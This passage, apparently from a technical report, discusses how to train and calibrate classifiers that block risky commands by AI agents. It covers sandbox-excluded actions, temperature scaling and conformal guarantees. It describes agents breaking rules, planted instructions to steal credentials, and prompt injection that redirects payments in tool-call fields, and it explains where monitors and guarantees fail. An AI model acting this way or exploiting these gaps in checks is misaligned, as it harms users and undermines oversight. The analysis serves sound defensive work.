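| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

Gemini's safety score was ten points higher with evidence from execution than with predictions, but the other two models' scores barely changed. The case for real execution looks much weaker here than in Caper. This is partly because a run in a copy covers a single action, and an agent can still break a rule later in the task. The harm in these tasks is also probably easier to recognise from the call. If a rule bans personal data from a report, a model can check by reading the report, whereas Wu and colleagues deliberately hid the harm in code. Since these tasks have no safe twins, false blocks show up only indirectly, through a lower completion score.

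Another experiment shows why harmless cases are needed. Zhao and colleagues reversed the predictions, so the software allowed the actions it would have blocked and blocked those it would have allowed. Qwen's completion score fell to 13.7, but its safety score rose to 90.1 because an agent that gets very little done breaks few rules. Gemini scored 4.7 for completion and a perfect 100 for safety. A high safety score therefore doesn't show that the predictions were right, and a company that judged its substitute evidence by the harm it prevented could easily adopt labels that are mostly false alarms.

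Zhao and colleagues also compared predictions with recorded runs, up to six steps ahead. For several models, the share of risky actions they identified fell sharply after the first step, even where overall accuracy held steady. Predictions are therefore weakest for delayed effects, which a recorder is also likely to miss. A model can also misjudge the current step. In one run, the agent requested a risk assessment before filing a compliance report. The model checked the report for personal data, found none and predicted no violation. The agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

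### Labelling the attempt

The company could also label what the agent tried to do, instead of asking what a blocked command would have done. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule for records of four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, working in controlled environments. For a run with a planted instruction to steal credentials, the label is safe if the agent refuses and unsafe if it calls a tool to send the credentials, whether or not the call succeeds. The result of the call serves only as supporting evidence.

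Counting only successful commands as harmful can give very different labels. Liu and colleagues had a language model write 600 commands in response to requests for attacks, then ran them in a sandbox that could reach only the local machine. They counted a command as harmful if a check allowed it and it succeeded. With no check, 449 commands succeeded, so the other 151, a quarter of the total, could never count as harmful. Some of these were probably broken, but an attack that needs an outside server would also tend to fail in this sandbox. The measure is reasonable for comparing checks on the same commands, which is how Liu and colleagues use it. Using it to label training data would repeat the mistake of treating blocked commands as harmless, because commands that failed in the sandbox would be labeled harmless too.

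Attempt labels put the blocked commands back into the training data, and they work well when the call makes the intention plain, such as sending a password to a stranger. They work less well when the harm depends on the system. If an agent proposes the billing command during planned maintenance, the attempt is the same in worlds A and B, so a reviewer still has to predict what will happen to the invoices. Feng and colleagues also give one label to a whole run, so for a classifier that classifies single commands, somebody would need to mark the step at which the run became unsafe.

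After ordinary training on the labelled records, the resulting classifier was right on 80.5% of 800 test runs, half of them unsafe. This was about the same as the best earlier classifier built for agents. A further training stage that rewarded correct verdicts raised its accuracy to 90.9%. Since the test labels follow the same rule as the training labels, these figures measure how well the classifier recognises attempts, and are only weak evidence of how often it would predict actual damage. The classifier was also right on 88% to 92% of cases in three benchmarks built by other researchers, so it hasn't merely learned patterns specific to one set of environments.

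### Writing the missing examples

If agents never propose a kind of command in the sandbox, the company has no attempts of that kind to label. It can add the missing inputs to its training data by asking a strong language model to write examples, such as deletions and deployments, and to label each as harmful or harmless. The quality of the labels seems to depend heavily on what the labelling model can see. Wu and colleagues gave two models the complete code of each tool and all the file changes it made, and both models judged every dangerous task and every harmless twin correctly, three times each. One of them, GPT-5.6 Luna, also served as Caper's approver. When it had only the conversation and the command, it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. A model asked to label `kubectl delete namespace billing` from its text alone also lacks the tool's code and the resulting changes, however strong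 the model is.

Using the same model to write and judge commands may also be a problem. One version of Liu and colleagues' system uses only fixed rules, and another sends borderline cases to a language model. On their main test set, adding the language model removed three false blocks and missed no additional dangerous commands. On the 600 written attacks, it raised the share that got past the check and succeeded from 37.3% to 52.5%. The same model had written the attacks, and they suggest that this made it too likely to allow them. They have not yet tested a judge from a different model family, so the cause remains uncertain. But labels from the model that wrote the commands could contain the same kind of error, and having that model recheck them might not reveal it.

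Synthetic data can also go through its own selection step. Suppose a model writes and labels 1,000 commands for the company. For 900 of them the answer is obvious, and 99% of the labels are right. The other 100 depend on the state of the system, and 70% of the labels are right. Overall, 96.1% are correct. The company then discards every example the model was unsure about, and these turn out to be the 100 difficult ones. The labels are now 99% correct, so a check of label quality would show an improvement, but the dataset has no examples of the commands for which the company most needed help.

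Combining existing collections creates a different problem, because the source of a command can reveal its label. Liu and colleagues' main test set has 220 dangerous commands and 329 safe ones. The dangerous ones come from Atomic Red Team (a library of simulated attacks), RedCode (a benchmark of risky code) and a short list of well-known attacks. The safe ones come from NL2Bash (a collection of commands paired with English descriptions) and a list of everyday developer commands. No source supplies both kinds. One dangerous command contains `$PathToAtomicsFolder`, a variable from the attack library. A classifier trained on such data could label that command correctly by recognising the variable, without learning anything about harm. Liu and colleagues' check is less exposed to this problem because it relies mainly on handwritten rules. They also made sure that no template had commands in both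 the tuning and the test data, but both sets draw on the same sources, so a classifier that had learned to recognise the sources would still do well on the test.

The choice of safe commands also affects the measured error rates. Liu and colleagues' full system blocked 0.9% of safe commands in the main test set, but between 8% and 13% in three further tests. Those tests drew on a pool of 547 safe commands, including 170 chosen because they look dangerous, such as a command that finds and deletes temporary files. These 170 commands probably explain the higher rate. Even this pool contains no harmless uses of `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights and is routinely used by developers to install software. A classifier trained on the pool, together with attacks that use `sudo`, could learn to treat every `sudo` command as harmful.

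With safe twins, a classifier can't infer the label from the source, because both versions of a task come from the same project and contain the same command. The company could write such pairs from its own projects. Wu and colleagues still had to exclude some of their 156 possible dangerous tasks. They dropped 15 because they couldn't write a compiled version with their template, and another 39 in which a tool copied a file and then deleted the original. In those 39, the user had asked for the file to be moved, so it was doubtful whether the deletion was harm at all. The remaining labels are unambiguous, but the benchmark contains no cases in which the user had authorised part of the damage.

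## Why calibration breaks down on rare and excluded actions

Suppose the company trains its classifier on a mix of logs and substitute evidence, and the classifier gives a command a 1% probability of harm. The company would allow the command if the true chance were about 1% and stop it if it were 40%. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 1% of the actions it scores at 1% turn out to be harmful. The usual test of calibration averages over all actions, so a classifier can do very well on it while scoring a small group of dangerous commands far too low.

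### Measuring the error

The test sorts actions into bins by score, then compares each bin's average score with the share of its actions that did harm. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the weighted average of these gaps, called the expected calibration error. For $n$ actions in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, a version for harm scores is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\left|\,h(B_m) - p(B_m)\,\right|$$

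where $p(B_m)$ is the average predicted probability of harm in a bin and $h(B_m)$ is the share that did harm. (Guo and colleagues compare the classifier's confidence in its verdict with its accuracy, and the published figures below do the same.)

Now take 10,000 actions, all scored at 1%. Most are ordinary, but 100 are hard cases such as remote deletions.

| Stratum | Actions | Score | Harmful actions | Share harmful | Calibration error |
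|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,900 | 1% | 99 | 1% | 0 |
| Hard | 100 | 1% | 40 | 40% | 39 points |
| All | 10,000 | 1% | 139 | 1.39% | 0.39 points |

The classifier understates the risk of the hard stratum by a factor of 40. That stratum causes 29% of the harm but makes up only 1% of the actions, and the overall calibration error is still just 0.39 points. Guo and colleagues found errors of 4 to 10 points in most of the image and text classifiers they tested.

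For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also describe the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin. It doesn't help here because all 10,000 actions have the same score, so they fall into the same bin however narrow the bins are, and the maximum is also 0.39 points. The company has to compute the error for each stratum, which requires labelled examples of the hard actions.

### Temperature scaling

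Developers often correct a miscalibrated classifier by temperature scaling. Before the classifier outputs a probability, it computes a logit $z$, the natural logarithm of the odds of harm. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature:

$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that best fits a set of labelled actions held out from training. A $T$ above 1 moves every probability towards 50%, and a $T$ below 1 moves it towards 0 or 100%, but neither changes the order of the scores.

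Temperature scaling works well when the held-out data resemble the data in use. Guo and colleagues used it to reduce one image classifier's calibration error from 16.5 percentage points to 1.3. But they assume that the training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution, and a sandbox that blocks dangerous commands breaks that assumption.

Even with labels for all 10,000 actions, temperature scaling barely helps the hard ones. The best fit uses a temperature of about 1.08, which raises every score from 1% (a logit of about −4.6) to 1.39%. This brings the pooled error to zero, but it reduces the hard stratum's error only from 39 percentage points to 38.6 and raises the ordinary stratum's from 0 to 0.39. Raising the hard actions' scores to 40% would take a temperature of about 11.3, which would raise the ordinary actions' scores to 40% as well.

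Temperature scaling also can't move a score across 50%, because it only rescales the logit. If harmful commands lost their labels at a constant rate, correcting for the loss means multiplying the odds by a fixed factor. That adds a constant to the logit, which temperature scaling can't do. Platt scaling, an older method that replaces $z$ with $az+b$, can add the constant, but the company would need labels from outside the selected logs to find it.

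### Why labels from permitted actions don't fix the excluded ones

Sometimes the company has too few examples. Suppose it has labels for 20 hard actions whose true harm rate is 40%. Usually between 4 and 12 of them will be harmful, giving an estimate between 20% and 60%. This is imprecise, but enough to show that a score of 1% is wrong. Low rates are harder to estimate, since even if all 20 runs are harmless, the true harm rate could still be as high as about 14%. More labelled runs would solve this problem, provided the company recalibrates the hard stratum separately. A temperature of 11.3, applied only to that stratum, would be enough.

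More runs from the same source don't help when the relation between a command's features and its harm differs between the logs and actual use. For example, 2.1% of the `rm -rf data` commands that the engineer approved were harmful, compared with 30% of those the agent proposed. If the company recalibrated on the approved deletions, the classifier would score the command at 2.1%, which is calibrated on the logs but about 28 percentage points too low for the agent's proposals.

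Studies of other classifiers have found that calibration gets worse when the data change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which accuracy got worse too. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models, which are language models that check chat prompts or responses for harmful content. They fitted each model's temperature on one small benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to the others. For Llama-Guard, this cut the calibration error on XSTest from 20.5 points to 9.4, but on harmful prompts from HarmBench the error only fell from 68.1 to 66.7. For MD-Judge, the XSTest temperature raised the average error from 11.4 to 14.5. The benchmarks differ in both the kind of text and the share of harmful content, so the results don't isolate one cause.

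The error also varied with the model that wrote the text. The guard model WildGuard had an error of 9.2 points on responses from the chat model Qwen and 37.3 points on responses from another chat model, Koala. Some of these groups of responses were small, but the company should probably recheck its classifier's calibration whenever it changes the agent's model, even if the classifier stays the same.

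The company has no labelled examples of `kubectl delete namespace billing`. Suppose a language-model classifier draws on its general training and gives the command a 95% chance of causing harm. The classifier is overconfident on the tests, builds and edits in the logs, so the company fits a temperature of 2 to those logs, which lowers the billing command's score to 81%. The new score is worse if the command destroys the invoices and better if the cluster keeps them. The logs are the same in either case, so the company can't use them to tell whether recalibration helped.

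### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, tend to give confident scores to inputs far from their training data. Such a classifier may therefore score an unfamiliar command near 0% or 100%, instead of giving it a score near 50% that the company could treat as a reason to abstain. A ReLU network is built from units that replace negative numbers with zero. It divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and its logit is a linear function of the input within each region.

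If an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, at distance $\alpha$ in direction $x$, the logit is

$$z(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v \cdot x) + a$$

where $v$ and $a$ are constants for that region. Unless $v \cdot x$ happens to be zero, the logit keeps growing in one direction and the probability approaches 0 or 1. For example, if the logit starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the network is 99.3% confident after ten units and 99.995% confident after twenty. A temperature of 2 only doubles the distance at which it reaches each level. Abstaining on low-confidence outputs doesn't help either, because the confidence is high.

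The theorem doesn't determine which verdict the network will be confident in, so a strange command could also get a confident "harmful". Classifiers don't all behave this way. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend on the distance to training examples, give nearly equal probabilities to every class when the input is far from all those examples.

The proof also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It doesn't cover language models either, since their input text comes from a finite vocabulary and they use operations that aren't linear within regions. The evidence for language models comes from experiments, mostly on chat moderation.

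Several of the guard models that Liu, Huang and colleagues tested made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. On prompts written to get past safeguards, WildGuard classified well, with an F1 score of 92.8%, but had a calibration error of 34.9 points. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of alarms that are correct.) Single words could also greatly change the predicted probability. Llama-Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% probability of being safe, but gave the one-word prompt "unsafe" an 18% probability.

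Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Safety Reconstructed* that this happens because developers train guard models to produce a single verdict word, which rewards the models for relying on short, telling fragments. When they revealed prompts to the models a little at a time, confidence often jumped from low to nearly certain as soon as a suspicious phrase appeared. Their own model, LLaDA-Guard, instead compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the whole text. Its average calibration error was 8.8 points, compared with 13.8 for Qwen3Guard, a leading conventional model. It also made fewer overconfident errors, defined as wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence.

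A command classifier could learn a similar shortcut. The company's logs contain only harmless uses of `kubectl`, so the classifier could treat the word as a sign of safety and confidently allow the billing command. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with commands that a sandbox excluded.

### Calibrating to the wrong labels

Even a classifier with plenty of labelled examples can only be calibrated to the labels it has. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-to-SQL system whose labels came from running code, as the company's do. The system wrote 50 database queries for each of 508 questions, grouped those that returned the same result, and answered from the largest group if it was large enough. The researchers set the minimum group size by conformal risk control, a method meant to keep the share of questions answered wrongly at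 or below a chosen level, here 10%. An answer counted as correct if it returned the same result as a reference query on the single database that comes with the benchmark.

A wrong query can pass this test by luck. Suppose a question asks for employees over 60 in Paris, and everyone over 60 in the database happens to work in Paris. A query that leaves out the city would still return the right table. The company makes the same mistake if it labels `make clean` harmless because every project in its sandbox is like workspace B.

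A stricter test runs both queries on dozens of databases with different contents and requires the results to match on all of them. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues regraded the same answers with this test, the measured risk rose by 2.73 to 10.23 points, depending on the model and on how they split the data. The risk could only rise or stay the same, because every answer that passed the stricter test had also passed the original one.

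Two SQL experts then judged the answers of two of the four models, without seeing either test's verdicts:

| Model | Intended limit | Risk by original test | Risk by stricter test | Risk by expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 10% | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 10% | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |

The stricter test was too lenient for one model and too harsh for the other. The experts considered 15% to 18% of the answers it accepted to be wrong, but agreed with only about 37% of its rejections. Some correct answers failed because the reference query was faulty. For example, the reference query for the phone number of a student called Timmothy Ward finds nobody because it searches for the name in lower case.

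The expert figures come from one run of each model on one benchmark. Where the experts found a question too vague to judge, the table uses the stricter test's result. When those questions were treated in other ways, the experts' figure was still 6 to 12 points above the risk the original test measured.

The company could build a stricter test by running each command in several copies of a system with different contents. One copy might have workspace A's Makefile, and another might have a cluster that erases stored data. This would expose some harm that a single copy would miss, but it could also flag damage that would never occur on the real system. Engineers would therefore need to check a sample of the results, including commands labelled harmless. When Liu, Qiao and colleagues had a language model recheck only the rejected answers, the system appeared safer than the original test had reported.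 Expert labels, which covered both accepted and rejected answers, showed that it was less safe than the original test had reported.

The choice of test also affected which confidence score looked best. In all 16 combinations of score and model, scores based on how many queries agreed did better when the same test was used to group the queries and to mark the answers. A classifier that uses effects recorded in a sandbox could get a similar advantage if the company also uses that sandbox to mark the classifier's verdicts.

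The percentages from the SQL study don't apply to commands. The queries only retrieve data, so anyone can run them on dozens of databases without risk, and each comes with a reference query. Commands have neither advantage. Harmful commands are also much rarer than wrong queries, so small labelling errors have larger effects. If 100 of 10,000 commands are harmful and a test wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it adds 99 false alarms and nearly doubles the apparent harm rate. Excluded commands also have no labels, while every answer in the SQL study had one, even if it was sometimes wrong.

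### When ranking is enough

The company arguably doesn't need accurate probabilities as long as dangerous commands score higher than harmless ones. A classifier can rank well even if it is poorly calibrated. In Lek and colleagues' tests, Qwen3Guard had the best average ranking performance despite its larger calibration error.

If the company uses the scores only to decide what to review first, they only need to rank the actions correctly. Suppose the classifier had scored the 100 hard actions at 2% and the 9,900 ordinary ones at 1%. The scores for the hard actions would still be 38 points too low, but engineers with time to review 100 actions would pick the hard ones and find 40 of the 139 harmful actions. If every action were scored at 1%, they would have to choose at random and would find one or two. The pooled calibration error is almost the same in both cases.

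Accurate ranking can also be enough for deciding which actions to allow or block, provided the company can set the threshold using labelled actions like those the classifier will be used on. On the ToxicChat benchmark, Qwen3Guard ranked prompts better than LLaDA-Guard, but at the standard 50% threshold its F1 score was 69%, compared with 78% for LLaDA-Guard. A different threshold might well have closed the gap, but choosing one would have required labelled prompts from ToxicChat or a similar source.

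The company does need accurate probabilities if it wants to promise a certain harm rate or weigh how likely a harm is against how bad it would be. For example, a 1% chance of losing the invoices may be worse than a 40% chance of deleting a folder that takes a minute to rebuild.

A good overall ranking can also hide failures among the commands that the classifier scores as safest. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 harmful commands, and the classifier scores 960 of them as riskier than every harmless command and the other 40 as safer than every harmless command. Its AUROC is 0.96, but any threshold that allows even one harmless command also allows all 40 of those harmful ones.

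*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in small language models that answer factual and medical questions. They measured uncertainty by how much a model's answers varied when they asked the same question repeatedly. For one model this measure had an AUROC of 0.84, yet no threshold could separate the many wrong answers that showed almost no variation from the many correct ones that looked the same. With another model, the error rate stayed well above the strict limits that the thresholds were set to meet. Adding a score from a second classifier, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, usually helped.

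The company can't assume that the classifier still ranks excluded commands correctly. Approvals based on information the classifier lacks can make it rank commands in the wrong order, as the engineer's did with deletions and package installations. A high AUROC on permitted actions is no evidence about where `kubectl delete` belongs in the ranking. To check, the company would need labelled examples in which the command caused harm and examples in which it didn't. With enough of them, it could also correct the predicted probability.

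## What conformal guarantees say about excluded actions

Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, guarantee a limit on a classifier's error rate without requiring calibrated probabilities, or even a good classifier. The company could apply one to its classifier's scores and claim, for example, that the classifier will wrongly allow at most 1% of actions. The theorem behind such a claim covers only new actions that resemble the labelled ones used to set the threshold, and it limits only the average error rate across them.

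### From scores to a guarantee

Conformal prediction starts with a score for how badly a label fits an action, such as one minus the probability the classifier assigns to that label. If the classifier gives a command a 10% chance of harm, the label "harmless" scores 0.1 and "harmful" scores 0.9. The company also needs a calibration set of labelled actions that it didn't use for training. It scores the true label of each of these actions and sorts the scores.

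With 199 calibration actions and a target of 95%, the threshold is the 190th smallest score. For a new action, the method outputs every label whose score is at or below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, the command with a 10% chance of harm gets only "harmless", while one with a 40% chance gets both labels.

The true label of the new action also has a score, although the company doesn't know it, which makes 200 scores with the other 199. If the new action comes from the same source as the calibration actions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the 190 smallest, in which case the set contains the true label. The argument also holds for a bad classifier, but its sets contain both labels more often.

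Conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration actions and the new action is equally probable. Independent draws from one source meet this condition, but sandbox logs followed by a command on a production machine generally don't.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other kinds of error. The company could use their version to choose a threshold $t$ and allow every action whose harm score is below it. Let $L_i(t)$ be 1 if calibration action $i$ is harmful and the classifier would allow it at threshold $t$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ calibration actions and a limit of $\alpha$, the company picks the most lenient $t$ for which

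$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(t) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 counts the new action as an error before its outcome is known. If the actions are exchangeable, then the probability that the new action is both harmful and allowed by the classifier is at most $\alpha$.

To see why, imagine that the company knew the new outcome and chose the most lenient threshold that kept the average loss over all $n+1$ actions within $\alpha$. The new action is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that threshold is also at most $\alpha$. In reality the company assumes the worst about the new action, so it chooses the same threshold or a stricter one. A stricter threshold never makes the classifier allow additional harmful actions, so the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

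That last step requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user chose. The share of allowed actions that are harmful doesn't satisfy the condition, because a stricter threshold can remove proportionally more harmless actions than harmful ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some losses of this kind by requiring a form of stability instead, which roughly means one extra calibration case has little effect on the result.

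The method works as the theorem predicts when the assumption holds. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images to keep the average share of a gut polyp that a model missed to at most 10%. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average on the remaining images was 9.87%. Random division makes the calibration and test images exchangeable. The company can't randomly divide its data this way to cover commands it never ran.

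### The number of harmful examples

Suppose the company calibrates on the 9,624 permitted commands from the earlier example, 20 of which are harmful, and sets a limit of 1%. If the classifier allowed every command, the left side of the rule would be 21/9,625, or 0.22%. This is within the limit, so the company ends up with a classifier that allows everything. But 2% of the commands the agent proposed were harmful, so without the sandbox the classifier would allow harmful commands at twice the limit.

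A limit on wrongly allowed actions as a share of all actions provides very little assurance when harm is rare. To limit the miss rate instead, the company has to calibrate on harmful actions alone, so $n$ becomes the number of harmful examples. Even if the classifier catches all of them, the left side of the rule is $1/(n+1)$, and the company can't guarantee a lower limit unless it blocks every action. A 1% limit therefore needs at least 99 harmful examples. With no harmful examples, the left side is $1/(0+1)$, or 100%, so there is no guarantee.

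| Labelled harmful actions | Lowest limit on the average miss rate | Lowest limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 4.8% | 14% |
| 52 | 1.9% | 5.6% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The row for 52 matches the number of real overeager actions in Anthropic's test of auto mode. Anthropic used those cases for tuning, so they would not be suitable for calibration.

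The two limits differ because the conformal guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as new actions, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A company has only one calibration set. With 99 harmful examples and a threshold just strict enough to catch them all, the true miss rate averages 1% across the calibration sets the company might have drawn, but it exceeds 1% for 37% of those sets and 2% for 14%. To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 harmful examples, all of them caught.

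### Averages over common and rare actions

Even with plenty of calibration data, one limit for all actions can hide a high error rate in a rare stratum. If a stratum makes up a share $p$ of the actions and has an error rate $r$, it contributes $pr$ to the overall rate. Since the overall rate is at most $\alpha$,

$$r \le \frac{\alpha}{p}$$

In the calibration example, hard cases such as remote deletions made up 1% of the actions. The classifier could wrongly allow every one of them and still meet a 1% limit on overall error, provided it made no other errors. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) give a medical example in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. A doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients.

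The company could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% for the hard actions by lowering the overall limit to 0.01%, which takes at least 9,999 calibration actions. It could also calibrate the hard stratum separately with 99 hard actions, though a mixed sample would need about 9,999 actions to include that many. The main advantage of separate calibration is that the strict threshold applies only to the hard actions, so the classifier can be more lenient with tests and edits.

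### Rare fields in tool calls

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems in agents that handle email, payments and similar office tasks. It studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, for example, hidden text in an email might redirect the payment to another account. The study sorted the fields of each tool call by role, such as "target" for where an action goes (a recipient or an account) and "credential" for something like a password. It counted an error when untrusted text had changed a field against the user's intent and the check let it through.

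Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on errors across all fields could permit errors in about 8% of target fields. In one test with a 10% overall limit, errors made up 2.9% of all fields, yet the check allowed every attacked target field.

Rahman and colleagues then calibrated each role separately for six language models:

| Role | Calibration fields per model | Lowest limit that the data could certify |
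|---|---|---|
| Target | 145–531 | 0.2%–0.7% |
| Credential | 0–22 | 6.7%–63.6% |
| Target, credential and command, pooled | about 200–700 | 0.14%–0.49% |

The limits for credentials are averages over 20 random splits of each model's data. The 63.6% figure is for Qwen2.5-7B, and some of its splits contained no credential fields. No model had enough credential fields for a 1% limit, so the researchers pooled credentials with targets and commands. They observed no errors on credentials, but the 1% guarantee applies to the pooled group as a whole. Credentials are a small part of that group, so their error rate could exceed 1% even if the group's did not. All six models' data combined contained only about 91 credential fields, and a 1% limit at 95% confidence would need roughly 300.

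Protecting the rare roles also reduced the share of tasks the agents completed. When the software rejected every flagged call, they completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 27.4% under a single overall limit and 35.1% with no check. Rahman and colleagues obtained these figures by replaying recorded sessions, so the agents could not try something else after a rejection. When the software restored the user's original value instead of rejecting the call, the agents completed 25.2%.

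In this benchmark, 85% to 94% of the target fields were under attack, and the guarantee covers attacked and ordinary fields together. If only one target field in a hundred were under attack, a check that let every attack through would still meet a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues suggest calibrating on attacked fields alone, much as the company would calibrate on harmful commands alone.

### Actions outside the support

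Separate calibration needs at least some examples from each stratum, and the company has none for `kubectl delete`. Suppose that 2% of the actions in use lie outside the support and that a 1% limit holds for the other 98%. In the worst case, the classifier misjudges every outside action:

$$0.98 \times 1\% + 0.02 \times 100\% = 2.98\%$$

The outside actions then cause two-thirds of the errors. A more general bound from Rahman and colleagues gives almost the same answer. It equals the limit plus the largest difference, for any group of actions, between the group's probability in the calibration data and its probability in actual use. Here that difference is two percentage points, so the bound is 3%. Using the bound requires knowing the difference, which the company can at best estimate from its log of removed and blocked commands.

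The 1% and 2.98% figures are shares of all actions. The miss rate, which counts only harmful actions, can rise far more. In the example with 10,000 proposals, the sandbox blocked 180 of the 200 harmful commands. If all 180 were of kinds that it always blocks, a 1% limit on the miss rate would hold only for the other tenth of the harmful commands. The miss rate over all harmful commands could then be as high as $0.1 \times 1\% + 0.9 \times 100\%$, or 90.1%.

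These are upper bounds, and a classifier with good prior knowledge could do much better. But the calibration step would return the same threshold whether the classifier blocked every excluded action or allowed every one.

Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested language models on data that differed from the calibration data in subject, in how often each answer was correct, or in the options offered. The models chose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news item or the purpose of a banking query. A model answered only if its conformal set contained a single option, with a target error rate of at most 10% among its answers. The error rate exceeded 10% in 9 to 14 of 27 tests. Changes in the data only partly explain this, because the conformal guarantee covers how often a set contains the right answer and doesn't limit the error rate among sets with a single option.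 With a threshold certified directly for the error rate, using a learned uncertainty score, the error rate exceeded the target in only 3 to 5 tests. But Saeed and colleagues acknowledge that no guarantee is possible for kinds of change absent from the calibration data.

### Weighting the calibration actions

If the mix of actions differs between the logs and actual use, the company can give more weight to actions that are underrepresented in the logs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) proves that this restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs changes but each input keeps the same chance of each outcome. The weight $w(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in use divided by its probability in the calibration data. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, as with the importance weights used to correct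 error rates.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They aimed for prediction ranges that contained the true value 90% of the time. After they changed the mix of test cases, ordinary conformal ranges contained it only 82.2% of the time, and weighted ones 90.8%. The weighted results varied more from one trial to the next because a few heavily weighted cases strongly influenced them.

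A common estimate of the loss is the effective sample size, $\left(\sum w\right)^2 / \sum w^2$. The earlier logs, with 5,000 file edits of weight 1 and 500 test runs of weight 10, contain 5,500 records but have an effective sample size of about 1,800. Some guarantees weaken more because they depend on the largest weight. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group has a weight of about 21. Any bound that scales with that weight effectively shrinks the whole calibration set by a factor of about 21.

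For a new action with input $x$, the weighted version of the threshold rule is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,L_i(t) + w(x)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha$$

Even if no calibration action counts as an error, the left side can't fall below $w(x)$ divided by the total weight. The calibration weights in the example add up to 10,000, so the lower limit is about 0.01% for a new file edit and 0.1% for a new test run. A command has a weight of 100 if the company ran a random 1% of its occurrences, and its limit is just under 1%. With a weight of 1,000, the limit is 9.1%. As a command's chance of getting a label approaches zero, its weight grows without bound and its lower limit approaches 100%.

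The formula behaves sensibly as long as a command has some chance of appearing in the calibration data, because less familiar commands are treated more cautiously. When that chance is zero, the weight is undefined. Tibshirani and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that every kind of input met in use can also occur in the calibration data.

A company that estimates its weights may not notice that it has broken this condition. The usual method is to train a second model to distinguish logged inputs from inputs met in use, then convert its probabilities into weights. The resulting weights are finite. If the second model gave `kubectl delete namespace billing` a weight of 20 because it looks like the harmless `kubectl get`, the lower limit would be 0.2%. The company would then get a threshold that appeared to satisfy a 1% limit but was based entirely on edits and test runs. *Unifying Different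 Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee is exact for the true weights and approximate for weights close to them. In this case, no finite weight is close to the true one.

### A guarantee for each command

Ordinary conformal prediction provides marginal coverage, a guarantee that holds on average over inputs. Someone about to run a particular command would prefer a guarantee for that command, which statisticians call conditional coverage. Earlier work proved that no useful method can provide conditional coverage for every input without assumptions about the data. When the outcome is a number, such as a change in blood pressure, a method that did so would have to give prediction ranges that are infinitely long on average.

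Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the cases, including groups that nobody has named in advance. A crude way to meet it is to replace the overall error limit $\alpha$ with $\alpha\delta$. For a 5% limit in every group with at least a tenth of the cases, the overall limit becomes 0.5%, so the prediction ranges have to be much wider. Their theorem shows that no method can produce substantially narrower ranges on average. Without assumptions about the data, the errors could be concentrated in a group that the calibration set gives no way to recognise.

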